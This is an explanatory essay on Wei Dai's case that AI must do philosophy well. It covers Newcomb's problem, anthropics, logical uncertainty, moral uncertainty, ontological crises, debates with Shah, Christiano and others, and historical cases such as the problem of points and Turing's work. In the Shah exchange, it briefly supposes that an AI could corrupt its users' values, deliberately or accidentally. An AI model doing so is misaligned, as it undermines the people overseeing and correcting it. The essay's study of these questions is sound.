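# Solving particular philosophical problems as a route to AI that does philosophy well

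## Metaphilosophy and the philosophical problems an AI would face

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning works or ought to work. Metaphilosophers ask, for example, what ethicists are doing when they argue about whether lying is wrong, and how anyone could tell that one of them had got it right. The subject has had an academic journal, *Metaphilosophy*, since about 1970. The idea that builders of AI need it too comes largely from Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency systems. He argued for it in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) and was still discussing it in a June 2026 interview with the research organisation Forethought.

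Dai worries that a machine can be very good at achieving its aims and still be wrong about which aims are worth having, or about what makes a choice good. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) he wrote that a powerful AI, or a civilisation of humans and AIs, would probably waste an astronomical amount of value if it acted on wrong philosophical ideas. This could happen even if the AI were neither hostile nor broken. It might do exactly what its builders asked and fill a galaxy with computers running simulated people, but be mistaken in thinking they are conscious.

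A very intelligent AI would not necessarily notice a philosophical mistake in its own design. Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* gives the example of an idealised agent that theorists often treat as a model of perfect rationality. The agent starts with a probability for every hypothesis that a computer program can express, giving shorter programs more weight (this starting assignment is the "universal prior"). It then revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in and picks the act with the highest expected value. If no program can compute the laws of the world, the true hypothesis starts with a probability of zero and stays there, because Bayes' rule works by multiplication. Any finite run of data fits some program, so the agent would keep finding longer programs and would never conclude, as a human could, that its prior had left something out.

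A reader of the essay asked why such an agent must be unable to see the flaw. Dai had in mind an agent that cannot revise its own starting point, and such an agent could not see it, but nobody builds real AI systems that way. The example therefore shows that great intelligence without philosophical ability is possible, but not how likely it is. That depends partly on why humans have the ability, which is puzzling because it is hard to see how it helped our foraging ancestors. Dai guessed that nearly every kind of mind has it, that evolution produced it as a by-product of something else, or that humans were just lucky, but he said he couldn't tell which guess was right. If nearly every mind has it, AI will have it too, without anyone having to design it in.

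### What Dai takes philosophy to be

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do with questions for which they have no established method. For example, whether it is wrong to delete a running simulation of a person is a philosophical question because people disagree even about what checking the answer would involve, whereas anyone with some patience can check whether 7,919 is a prime number. This would explain philosophy's poor reputation for results. Once somebody finds a method for a question, it becomes part of physics, economics or psychology, and only the questions that still lack a method remain in philosophy.

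Dai then argues that some questions lack a method because they are unlike the cases people learned from. Machine learning researchers call this a distributional shift: the inputs a system meets differ from those in its training data. Humans sometimes notice when this happens, feel confused and stop to think. One of Dai's examples is a thought experiment that asks whether torturing one person is worse than putting a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye of each of an enormous number of people. Another is whether insects, or programs trained by reward, deserve moral concern. In 2019, he wrote that machine learning systems extrapolate more or less at random in such cases. Systems then were much weaker than today's, and how far his claim still holds needs testing.

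A reader proposed a more deflationary account of confusion. If a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row and then lands tails, a Bayesian agent's beliefs about the coin spread out, and the agent does well to explore for a while before betting again. This account seems right for coins but less so for the dust specks, where there is no agreed list of hypotheses for the beliefs to spread over.

Dai also describes philosophy as slow but general problem solving. He knows of no reason to think any kind of problem is beyond it, but a person can spend a lifetime on one question without gaining much confidence in an answer, and humanity has spent thousands of years on some questions. A proof ends the debate in mathematics, but in philosophy there may be no fixed number of rounds of argument that settles a question. He compares philosophy to a theoretical computer, described by the AI researcher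 Jürgen Schmidhuber, that may edit its earlier output. The computer counts as having solved a problem once it stops editing, but an observer can't know that it has stopped for good.

Because philosophy is so slow, it makes sense to use it to find faster methods. Dai thinks people did this historically when they used philosophy to work out the scientific method, then left most scientific questions to that method. Metaphilosophy would apply the same approach to philosophy itself. One commenter objected that philosophers are good at asking questions and at separating out parts for a science to answer, but terrible at answering anything themselves. If that fully describes philosophy, an AI that had mastered it would give its builders better questions, but they would still have to get the answers from somewhere else.

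### Five problems

Five particular problems can serve as test cases. The most famous comes from decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational.

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist who had thought of it. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before you choose, a very reliable predictor has forecast your choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

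| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. Philosophers call this reasoning dominance. Yet most people who take one box end up rich, unlike most who take both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Nozick's point was that dominance here conflicts with the standard principle of maximising expected utility, the average value of an act's outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

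Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by what choosing it indicates about the world. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so a follower of EDT takes one box. With these payoffs, the same is true for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by what it causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the two theories differ in whether the probabilities they use track causal dependence or merely evidential dependence. The choice can't change whether the money is already in the box. If *q* is the probability that it is, one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, so a follower of CDT takes both whatever *q* is.

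For humans the predictor is a fiction. For a computer program it is fairly ordinary, because anyone with a copy of the program can run it in advance and see what it does. An AI would therefore need some policy for these cases, and philosophers don't agree on one. (Dai's own proposal, updateless decision theory, has the agent follow whichever policy looked best before it observed anything.)

Because programs can be copied, an AI would also face problems of self-location, or uncertainty about who, where or when one is, which philosophers study under the name anthropics. Suppose an operator tosses a fair coin and, if it lands tails, makes two extra copies of a running AI, so that three programs wake up with identical memories. If it lands heads, only one program wakes up. A program that wakes up knows all this. How confident should it be that the coin landed tails? Two arguments seem sound on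 their own but give different answers. Counting the programs that could be having this experience gives three quarters, while relying on the fairness of the coin gives one half.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things that already follow from what one knows. For example, the definition of pi fixes its digit at position 10^100, but nobody has the computing power to find it. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so it requires probability 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. No finite machine can meet this requirement for all logical truths. A probability of one in ten for each digit looks sensible, but it is much harder to state a general rule that explains why, and how such estimates should change as the machine keeps thinking without receiving new evidence.

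An AI may also face moral uncertainty, where it knows the facts but not which moral theory is right. For example, it might have to allocate a hospital's last doses of a drug, which could save either one patient aged twenty or two aged eighty. More medical knowledge wouldn't settle whether to count lives or years of life, but the AI would still have to choose who gets the doses.

The last problem is ontological change. An agent's ontology is the set of objects and properties it uses to describe the world, and its goals are usually stated in the same terms. An engineer in 1780 might have wanted to keep as much caloric as possible in a boiler, caloric being the weightless fluid that many chemists thought heat was. Physicists later explained heat as the motion of molecules instead, and the engineer could have restated the goal in those terms fairly easily. An AI with the goal of protecting persons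 could find its goal harder to restate if nothing in its best physics corresponded neatly to "person". An agent is in an ontological crisis when its goals are stated in an ontology it has had to give up.

### How one problem led Dai to the next

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai describes how earlier questions led him to metaphilosophy, giving his approximate age at each step. At ten he liked science, and at fifteen he discovered a whole field about why the scientific method works. By twenty he thought that Bayesian probability together with the universal prior answered that field's questions elegantly. Then he found puzzles this answer didn't cover, about copying, forgetting and not knowing which observer one is. At twenty-five he moved to decision theory, looking for where probability comes from. He and others made some progress there too, but didn't fully solve it. At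 thirty-five he asked where decision theory comes from. The answer seemed to be that it comes from philosophers doing philosophy, so he started asking what doing philosophy is.

Each time, the solution to one problem turned out to depend on another that was still open. Dai says that anyone who keeps asking what a method rests on will end up at metaphilosophy. He estimates that at each step, 90 to 99% of the people who had come that far went no further, and he was puzzled to find himself nearly alone at the end.

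A commenter who had followed much the same path to metaphilosophy argued that if thinking hard enough about any problem leads there, the category is so broad that it has probably stopped meaning anything. He thought humans are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and he expected to clear up more philosophical confusion by building a company than by thinking in isolation. When Dai asked which philosophical questions that would clarify, the answers were mostly about the commenter's own decisions and values. Still, the criticism has some force. One person's history can show that these problems are connected, but not that moving to a more general problem was the best way to make progress on them. Dai himself says that he wasn't making much progress on metaphilosophy.

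### The argument from philosophical difficulty

The practical side of the case is in Dai (2019), *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. A good long-term future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that are hard for humans. Assuming that everything else about AI goes well, Dai knew of five ways in which this part might go well too:

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems beforehand and program in the answers.
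2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program in that.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or consults simulated humans.
4. Humanity stops technological progress some time after AI arrives but before settling space, and spends thousands or millions of years on philosophy.
5. AIs remain corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from their users, and enough users care about philosophy that the AIs keep them safe until the answers come.

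Dai claims that something is likely to go wrong on each of these routes, given competition, poor coordination and errors in human judgement.

Dai had gone through the first three in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013). Programming in the answers requires people to foresee every philosophical problem the AI will ever face. He could name some, such as copyable agents and changes of ontology, but he could not know which he had missed.

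The second route is what Dai calls white-box metaphilosophical AI, whose builders understand philosophy well enough to specify "doing philosophy" as an algorithm. There was no visible progress on this approach, but Dai thought it was perhaps the most promising, mainly because so few people had tried it that there was no strong evidence it was superhumanly hard.

The third route is black-box metaphilosophical AI, in which the machine uses the minds of human philosophers to answer its questions and the builders never learn what those minds are doing. That makes it difficult to test. The problem is worse in some designs because the AI would need superhuman power before it could simulate its philosophers, so nobody could safely test it first. Until it could simulate them, it would have great power but no ability to do philosophy. Real designs might mix the two approaches.

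In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai gives a more detailed reason to distrust the black box. He divides philosophical reasoning into proposing new arguments, evaluating existing ones, and updating a hidden mental state that changes how one does both. A model trained on what philosophers write might learn to evaluate arguments. He doubted that it could learn to propose them, because there are too few examples, or learn how the hidden state updates, because nobody can observe it. Language models now produce many new arguments, which makes the first doubt look weaker. The second is harder to dismiss, because a model that imitates philosophers could agree with them on everything anyone has checked and still reach different conclusions after a thousand years of reflection.

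Readers questioned the overall argument. Shmi said that claims of the form "there are only so many ways" usually reflect a lack of imagination. Dai replied that these were only the ways he and others had come up with, and that years of searching without finding an easy one is some evidence of difficulty. William_S asked whether a pretty good future needs all this philosophy, or only the best possible future does. Dai granted a significant chance that humanity gets lucky here, but he didn't want to rely on it.

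The most substantial disagreement came from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who thought that the fifth route would probably just work. Dai replied that an AI could corrupt its users' values, deliberately or accidentally, perhaps even by asking them questions. Shah answered that a corrigible AI could help its overseers with that problem and with metaphilosophy, so he questioned the need to hurry. Dai responded that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, and that an AI built before people had made progress on it would probably be little help. Shah suspected that AI might even narrow the gap between technical and philosophical ability, since humans are only just capable of philosophy and there is more room to improve, though he called his intuitions on this fragile. Dai expected the market to pay for technical skill and neglect philosophical skill.

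Shah's patience looks reasonable if AI's philosophical ability keeps pace with its technical ability. If it lags badly, the AI that was supposed to help will be worst at what people need from it. Neither Shah nor Dai had data on this in 2019. In *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), a list of AI risks he has tried to make visible to others, Dai still described AI's philosophical competence as neglected. The following year, Forethought asked him whether it will lag dangerously behind coding, maths and science.

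Should someone who wants to work on this now take problems like the five above one at a time and draw general lessons from them, or study philosophical reasoning itself and try to give an AI the general capacity for it?

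## The arguments for starting with particular problems and for starting with philosophy itself

People who favour starting with particular problems mostly give their reasons in passing, in the middle of other discussions. Put together, the reasons make an argument with four premises:

1. People can test answers to particular problems, because a wrong answer tends to lead to a contradiction, a losing bet or a theorem that rules it out.
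2. An AI will need the answers anyway, so the work pays off even if it teaches nothing general.
3. Lessons from one problem carry over to others.
4. Visible progress attracts researchers.

### Catching wrong answers

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays $1.20 and collects $1 whether or not it rains. You can see that she has made a mistake without having a theory of what probability is.

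A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* used Dutch books to explain how philosophy works when it works. People learn rules of thumb in areas where they get feedback, such as sports betting, then apply them to abstract questions. Socrates did something similar when he argued that virtue is probably the same in men and women because health and strength are. The commenter thought this fails more often than it succeeds, and that the errors grow as people move further from the cases where they tested the rule. Dai doubted that this described his own work. The only borrowed rule he could find in it was something like "computer science is cool, let's apply it to philosophy", which is too coarse to explain any detailed reasoning.

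Dai does think some problems are easier to test than others. In *On the purposes of decision theory research* (2019), he wrote that decision theory seemed more tractable than the question of how to tell whether a physical system is having a good or a bad experience. His reason was that a decision theory has to solve so many problems at once that clear progress is easier to detect. For example, a theory fails visibly if it gives a sensible answer to Newcomb's problem but breaks down when someone copies the agent. He also expected less of the back-and-forth between rival camps that is common elsewhere in philosophy, though he admitted that the lack of clear progress in recent years could be evidence against his view.

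Newcomb's problem shows the limits of such tests. People who take one box point to their winnings, and people who take both reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. Both sides agree on the payoffs but disagree about whether these show who chose badly. Such tests are useful for ruling out answers that all sides recognise as failures, such as the forecaster's, but much less useful for choosing among the rest.

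### Whether an AI needs the answers

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano challenged the idea that an AI needs the answers in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* (Arbital was an online reference site). The usual recipe for a rational agent is to choose the action *a* with the highest value of

E[U(*w*) | do(*a*)],

which is how good the world *w* can be expected to be, given that the agent does *a*. Before anyone can use the recipe, they have to say what "given that the agent does *a*" means, and this is exactly where causal and evidential decision theory disagree. Christiano replaces U with a different function, U′(*a*), defined as how good he would judge the action *a* to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI then chooses the action with the highest expected U′(*a*).

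In Newcomb's problem, an AI built this way would estimate which choice Christiano would endorse after thinking about it for as long as he liked, rather than follow a built-in instruction to use CDT or EDT. If it estimated a 70% chance that he would endorse taking one box and a 30% chance that he would endorse taking two, it would weigh those chances together with how bad he would think each mistake was.

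Christiano concedes that the AI still has to reason about consequences somehow, so the engineering problem remains, but the builders avoid committing themselves to a philosophical answer. To the objection that the reflection would have to foresee the consequences of every action, he replies that it only needs to be as wise as the AI, since consequences the AI can't anticipate couldn't guide its choice anyway. He is more worried that a real AI wouldn't run through every action and score it. It would also have to decide what to think about, and decision theory might help people see how goal-directed behaviour comes out of a mixture of shortcuts and goal-directed parts. He calls this the best reason to study decision theory now, but a weaker and subtler one than people often assume. *Desiderata for decision theory* puts more weight on a similar point, listing directing reasoning processes as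 one of decision theory's two purposes, alongside directing autonomous agents.

An AI could also get stuck with a bad answer. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* warns that an AI that starts with the wrong decision theory, badly wrong starting probabilities or a mistaken way of handling infinity might never correct them. It proposes an AI that does whatever its overseer would most approve of, so that people can leave a decision open until the situation arises. If that works, an AI needs to be able to change its answers more than it needs to start with the right ones. Soares and Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), were less willing to wait. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, they put decision theory and logical uncertainty on their research agenda and discussed which research people cannot delegate.

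If Christiano is right, solving decision theory early is much less urgent, but the case for understanding philosophical reasoning is stronger. His AI has to predict the result of an "idealized process of reflection", so somebody has to describe that process or trust the AI's guess about it. A bad process would lead to bad conclusions about decision theory and everything else.

### Lessons and recruits

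How far philosophical skill transfers from one problem to another is an empirical question, but it may not transfer automatically. One commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, apparently the AI alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, held a view of philosophy close to Dai's but added that the reasons some questions lack agreed criteria of success may be partly coincidental. If so, self-location and moral uncertainty might have nothing in common except that lack, and solving one would teach little about the other.

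Even where a solved problem holds a lesson about method, someone has to look for it. Another commenter suspected that most people who accept something like updateless decision theory never wonder how its inventors came up with it, or try to recreate that thinking in themselves. A third proposed studying the cases where someone became much less confused and turned an unanswerable question into a technical problem, and asking who did it and why. This is a way of working on metaphilosophy, but it uses particular problems as its data.

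The premise about recruits has the most direct support. A commenter told Dai that anyone starting a field has to show that its problems are tractable as well as interesting, and compared three attempts. The online movement to improve human rationality attracted a large community through essays and fiction but produced few results. MIRI attracted a smaller group of researchers, who made slow but visible progress, mostly outside peer-reviewed journals. Researchers at the large AI companies publish at well-known conferences, earn good salaries and see their work used in products. Dai had done none of this for metaphilosophy, and the commenter thought that ten years of regular progress reports would have attracted at least a small following.

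This explains why metaphilosophy has few researchers without showing that it is a bad subject. As another commenter pointed out, most ideas from one person without an institution get little uptake. Published results can also be a misleading sign of progress. A former philosophy graduate student told Dai that the academic job market rewarded people for being dogmatic, and recalled a professor's cynical theory that authors shouldn't mention an interesting flaw in their own argument, because a reviewer who spots it will recommend publication in order to write the reply. A field that recruits by publishing results will get more results, but some will be papers that leave out flaws their authors knew about.

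Wei Dai's later advice is somewhere in between. In an Effective Altruism Forum comment, he wrote that he didn't necessarily want philosophers to try to solve the hard problems of AI safety directly, because so few philosophers work on it. He would rather they first made the problems more legible to AI researchers, decision makers and the public. Particular problems seem well suited to this, since a problem like Newcomb's is much easier to explain to a decision maker than the nature of philosophical reasoning.

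### The case for philosophy itself

Dai spent years on decision theory, so it may seem odd that he is also the main advocate of the other strategy. *On the purposes of decision theory research* explains how the two fit together. He lists four things that decision theory research is useful for:

- learning about the nature of rationality and of philosophy, including whether real progress in decision theory is possible and which cognitive processes produce it, and so helping with metaphilosophy and the theory of norms and morality
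- understanding how AI could go wrong because of flawed decision procedures
- making progress on related puzzles such as free will, anthropic reasoning and logical uncertainty
- firming up the foundations of human rationality.

He also says that it is not meant to supply the correct decision theory for programmers to build or train into a superintelligent AI, or to help anyone argue that a particular AI has no decision-theoretic flaws.

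A reader objected that most of the useful purposes Dai gave for studying decision theory would also justify many other kinds of research, such as philosophical work on the replication crisis in science. Dai agreed that he hadn't compared decision theory with the alternatives before choosing it. He had since considered them and added direct work on metaphilosophy to his interests. He wrote the essay only to explain why he still cared about decision theory even though he wasn't optimistic that anyone would solve it definitively.

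His reasons for working on philosophical reasoning itself also come to four premises:

1. People can't solve a problem like decision theory well enough to stop worrying about flaws in the answer.
2. Finding a method is easier than getting the answers without one.
3. A roughly right way of doing philosophy tends to correct itself, and a roughly right decision theory may not.
4. If people build superintelligent AI, they will need it to do philosophy for them, because otherwise philosophical progress will fall disastrously far behind other progress.

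A critic in the same discussion asked why Dai had given up on showing that an AI is free of flaws, and how people could trust an AI to remove its own flaws if they can't verify that it has none. The critic granted that it is easier to build an AI that fixes its weaknesses within a hundred years than one that has none on the first day, but saw no definitive evidence that the harder goal is impossible. Dai replied that nobody has a formal definition of a decision-theoretic flaw, and that any such definition might itself be flawed. Researchers could search the AI or the definition for any number of hours and still miss something.

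The critic also argued that any solution at the level of method is trivially a solution to the particular problem, so the two goals are the same. Dai accepted this but said that the route matters. To factor a large number, for example, it is much easier to look for an algorithm than to try to factor the number yourself.

Someone who tries to factor 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in turn will fail 22 times before reaching 83. Someone who looks for a difference of two squares will see that 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97, and can use the same trick on other numbers. But the trick is quick only when the two factors are close together, and the easiest way to find that out is to try it on a lot of numbers. A person who had never factored anything would be unlikely to invent the trick. People can also check any factorisation in seconds by multiplying, so they can discard bad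 algorithms quickly. Nobody has an equivalent check for a method of doing philosophy, so the analogy supports looking for a good method more than it supports expecting to recognise one.

Dai makes a large exception for work on particular problems that helps people understand the method. Someone who works on Newcomb's problem and keeps track of which arguments changed people's minds, and why, is following his advice. The exception does not cover working on decision theory in the hope of finishing it, handing the result to an AI and regarding the matter as closed. Dai went further in an earlier comment, quoted in the essay, where he thought it might be dangerous to put superhuman amounts of computation into anything except philosophy, at least until that philosophical work gave reason to do something else.

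### The basin of attraction

If people can never be sure that they have found every flaw in a decision theory, the same seems true of a theory of philosophical reasoning. Dai responds in *On the purposes of decision theory research* with a guess that correct metaphilosophy has a bigger "basin of attraction" than correct decision theory. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system ends up in the same state, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl settles at the bottom. An AI that began with a slightly wrong way of doing philosophy could use it to find and fix a mistake, then use the improved version to find the next one.

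A decision theory may not work like this. Suppose an agent that follows CDT can rewrite its own code, and a predictor is going to scan it tomorrow. Rewriting itself tonight to take one box would cause the predictor to put the million in, so CDT recommends it. But if the predictor scanned the agent yesterday, rewriting itself can't affect whether the million is there, so the agent won't make that change and will take both boxes. It has made every change that looks good by its own standard, but anyone who thinks that taking one box is right in both cases will say that it still chooses wrongly in the second.

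Dai says it seems clear that humans aren't using a decision theory that would lead them to the correct one, but plausible that they have a metaphilosophy that would lead them to the correct metaphilosophy. This is weak evidence. By his own account in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, philosophers split roughly in half on Newcomb's problem, and humans do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognise good philosophy. Perhaps people are converging very slowly, or perhaps their starting points differ enough that further thought would lead them to different conclusions.

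Commenters gave reasons for both possibilities. One suggested that a mind's starting probabilities and decision theory might be free choices, like its goals, so even flawless reasoners could differ. Builders would then have to give an AI the same starting points as humans, because reflection wouldn't supply them. Another argued that ideas which are simple and useful in many possible worlds will turn up in many kinds of minds, and that the ability to reason about such ideas is useful too. That would make the basin wide, and practical AI would be unlikely to struggle with philosophy. Connor Leahy had told Dai that he expected to learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking alone. He suggested that there may be no correct metaphilosophy, a possibility Dai had also considered and wished more people would study.

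### Replies to Dai

Kosoy mainly proposed starting with a theory of agents instead. With a mathematical theory of what agents are and how they learn, researchers could build models of agents that reason about philosophical questions, and each model would answer a special case of metaphilosophy. One model might describe an agent that invents a theory of agents to improve its own thinking. Another might describe an agent that formalizes its intuitive knowledge of its own values, which Kosoy compares to translating from a private language into a public one. Researchers might also prove theorems about when learning systems become agents of a particular type.

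Those theorems would be relevant to Dai's guess, because a theorem about which starting points lead to the same kind of agent describes a basin of attraction. They wouldn't show that the agent's philosophical views were correct. The proposal also has features of both strategies, since a theory of agents is a particular problem whose solution its supporters hope will apply generally. A 2018 post listed on LessWrong's *Meta-Philosophy* page describes agent foundations, the field that MIRI's program belongs to, as "formalizing metaphilosophical competence".

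Kosoy added that anyone who tries to solve a philosophical problem, including metaphilosophy itself, already relies on some metaphilosophy, so people may as well start with an informal standard. Hers is that an answer is good if it seems intuitive, consistent and simple after enough reflection, which includes checking special cases and connecting the answer to data. Another commenter replied that intuitions vary, which is one reason philosophers don't converge.

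A different commenter compared the circle to how programmers build compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. They use a crude compiler to produce a better one, then use that one to produce the next. The comparison makes the circle look harmless, although a compiler can pass its errors on to its successors. Both strategies have the problem of depending on an unproven starting point, so it isn't much of a reason to choose one over the other.

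Leahy's objection is harder to answer. He asked what kinds of questions people can make progress on without constant contact with reality, since that is how humans normally learn hard things. Physicists build particle accelerators to get evidence about fundamental questions, and he thought people who want to understand philosophy's fundamentals should expect to do something equally demanding, such as building institutions. As a test, he proposed that anyone who had really solved metaphilosophy should be able to do remarkable things, like inventing new forms of science very quickly.

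Mathematics is an obvious exception to Leahy's rule, because mathematicians can find their mistakes through proof, without observing the outside world. Proofs can also catch some mistakes in decision theory and logical uncertainty. A general theory of philosophy can be checked by proof or experiment only if someone tries it on particular problems. In practice, anyone who takes Leahy seriously therefore has reason to work on particular problems, whatever they hope to learn from them.

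Dai persists with metaphilosophy partly because he thinks it is the AI-related topic he could work on that is least likely to make things worse. He also hopes that a convincing theory of ideal philosophical reasoning would persuade many people to trust an AI that followed it. People who can't judge the AI's philosophy themselves might have little other reason to trust it.

### The factual disagreements

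Much of the dispute comes down to claims that evidence could support or undermine:

1. Solving one philosophical problem has often produced a method that worked on others. History can show how often, and whether the people who found the method were looking for one. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* cites logic and decision theory as methods that replaced case-by-case philosophy, but each also began with particular puzzles.
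2. People and AI systems that improve at one kind of philosophical question also improve at unrelated kinds. If they don't, working through problems one at a time will produce a collection of specialists.
3. Reasoners who start from different assumptions come closer together as they reflect for longer, even if they can't copy each other. Dai's guess about the basin predicts this. Lasting disagreement among careful reasoners would count against it, especially if they had all seen the same arguments.
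4. An AI that starts with a bad decision theory or bad priors will notice and change them if it is able to. Researchers could build a known flaw into a system and see whether it finds it. Christiano's case for waiting is much stronger if it usually does.
5. AI gets better at philosophy as fast as it gets better at mathematics and programming, without anyone working on philosophy in particular. If so, there is less need for either strategy.
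6. The philosophical problems that people have already listed include most of those that an AI will face. If important new ones keep turning up, no program of solving them in advance can finish, and the AI will need some general ability to deal with the rest.

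## Cases where solving one philosophical problem produced a general method

The history of ideas has some well-known cases in which an answer to one puzzle became a tool for many others. To count as a general method, an answer should meet three conditions:

1. It solves problems that its inventors did not use in devising it. Otherwise it may just fit one case.
2. People with other philosophical views can use it. Adding up happiness settles many moral questions for a utilitarian, but not for someone who thinks other things matter too.
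3. It ends disputes that argument had not ended.

### The problem of points

Two gamblers each put 32 pistoles (gold coins) into a pot, and the first to win three games takes all 64. They have to stop when one has won two games and the other has won one. How should they divide the money?

For a long time, nobody could say which calculation would divide the stakes fairly. In 1494 the Italian mathematician Luca Pacioli divided them in proportion to the games each player had won, which would give the leader two thirds. Niccolò Tartaglia objected in 1556 that under this rule, if a long match stopped after one game, the winner of that game would take everything. He thought judges rather than mathematicians should settle the question, and that any answer would leave someone with grounds for complaint.

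The Chevalier de Méré, a gambler, put the problem to Blaise Pascal, who discussed it with Pierre de Fermat in 1654 in letters now translated as *Correspondence on the Problem of Points* (2009). Pascal solved it by ignoring the games already played and asking what each player would have after the next one. If the leader wins it, he gets all 64 pistoles. If he loses it, the score is level and each player takes back 32. He is certain of 32 and has an even chance of the other 32, so he should take 32 + 16 = 48 if they stop now. Pascal could then work backwards from that number to the division at earlier scores.

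| Score | Leader's share if he wins the next game | Leader's share if he loses it | Fair share now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | 64 | 32 | 48 |
| 2–0 | 64 | 48 | 56 |
| 1–0 | 56 | 32 | 44 |

Each fair share is the average of the two numbers before it. Mathematicians now call such an average an expectation.

Fermat counted possibilities instead. At 1–0 the leader needs two more wins and his opponent needs three, so four more games are sure to settle the match. Four games can turn out in 16 equally likely ways, and the leader wins at least two games in 11 of them. He should get 11/16 of the pot, which is 44 pistoles, the same amount Pascal's method gives.

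The mathematician Gilles de Roberval objected to counting four games, because real players stop as soon as somebody has won. Pascal replied that two players could agree to play all four without changing anything, because only one of them could reach his target in those games. But he thought Fermat's count would fail for three players. Suppose the first needs one more win and the others need two each. Three more games can go 27 ways, and in some of them two players reach their targets. Pascal split the pot equally between them in those cases and got shares of 16, 5½ and 5½ out of 27, while his own method gave 17, 5 and 5.

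Fermat answered that if the first player wins the next game, it makes no difference that the third player wins the two after it. Crediting each of the 27 possible sequences to whoever reaches the required number of wins first gives the three players 17, 5 and 5. For Roberval's benefit, Fermat also calculated the first player's share without imagining games after the match was decided, by adding that player's chances of winning in exactly one, two or three games (1/3 + 2/9 + 2/27 = 17/27). Pascal, who had raised the difficulty on 24 August, wrote on 27 October that he was perfectly satisfied.

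Expectation meets all three conditions. Christiaan Huygens based a short textbook on it in 1657, and mathematicians later used it to price annuities and insurance. People who otherwise disagree can also use it. For example, causal and evidential decision theorists both rely on it. Nobody now defends Pacioli's division.

Expectation does not settle how much weight people should give to averages. In the St. Petersburg game, which goes back to a 1713 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and doubles the prize for every tails before that. The expected prize is infinite, but hardly anyone would sell their house to play. Philosophers and economists still disagree about how to respond.

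### The decision problem

In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann described the decision problem, or Entscheidungsproblem, as the main problem of mathematical logic. They wanted a mechanical procedure for determining whether any given formula in the basic logic of "all" and "some" is provable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, Heinrich Behmann, another member of Hilbert's circle, compared such a procedure to the philosophers' stone because it would let mathematicians leave proving theorems to labourers.

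Logicians had found procedures for parts of this logic, such as formulas that attribute properties to things but never relate one thing to another. Hilbert expected somebody to find the rest. John von Neumann suspected that no general procedure existed, but wrote in 1927 that there was no clue how to prove it. Producing a procedure is enough to show that one exists, but proving that none exists requires saying what counts as a procedure, and logicians had only an informal idea of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that they meant a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without any insight or ingenuity, but nobody had said precisely what "insight" was.

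Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, got around this by asking what a clerk does when calculating by hand. The clerk writes symbols in the squares of a sheet of paper, which can be treated as one long tape. There can be only finitely many kinds of symbol, because otherwise some would look almost identical. The clerk can also take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. For example, nobody can see at once whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Turing argued that the clerk also needs only finitely many states of mind. At each step, the current state and the symbols in view determine which symbol to write, where to look next and which state to go into, so a simple machine can carry out the same steps.

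For readers uneasy about states of mind, Turing added another version that replaces them with written notes. In it, a clerk does one step, leaves a note saying how to continue, then goes away and forgets everything.

With this definition he could prove things about every possible procedure. Suppose a machine D could inspect the description of any machine and determine whether that machine prints digits forever. Someone could then use D to build a machine H that goes through all machine descriptions in order and skips those that fail D's test. For the nth description that passes, H prints the nth digit of that machine's output. H always has another digit to print, so it passes the test itself. But when H reaches its own description, it has to copy a digit that it is still trying to find. H gets stuck, which contradicts D's result, so D cannot exist.

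Turing then showed that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine ever prints a 0. Finally, he wrote a logical formula for each machine that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0. By determining whether each formula is provable, Hilbert's procedure would also determine whether each machine ever prints a 0, which Turing had just proved impossible.

The definition soon proved useful elsewhere. Turing's paper also describes a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine when that machine's description is written on its tape. Almost every modern computer works on this principle. Mathematicians have since used the definition to show that many other problems have no general solution, including some in algebra that have no obvious connection with logic.

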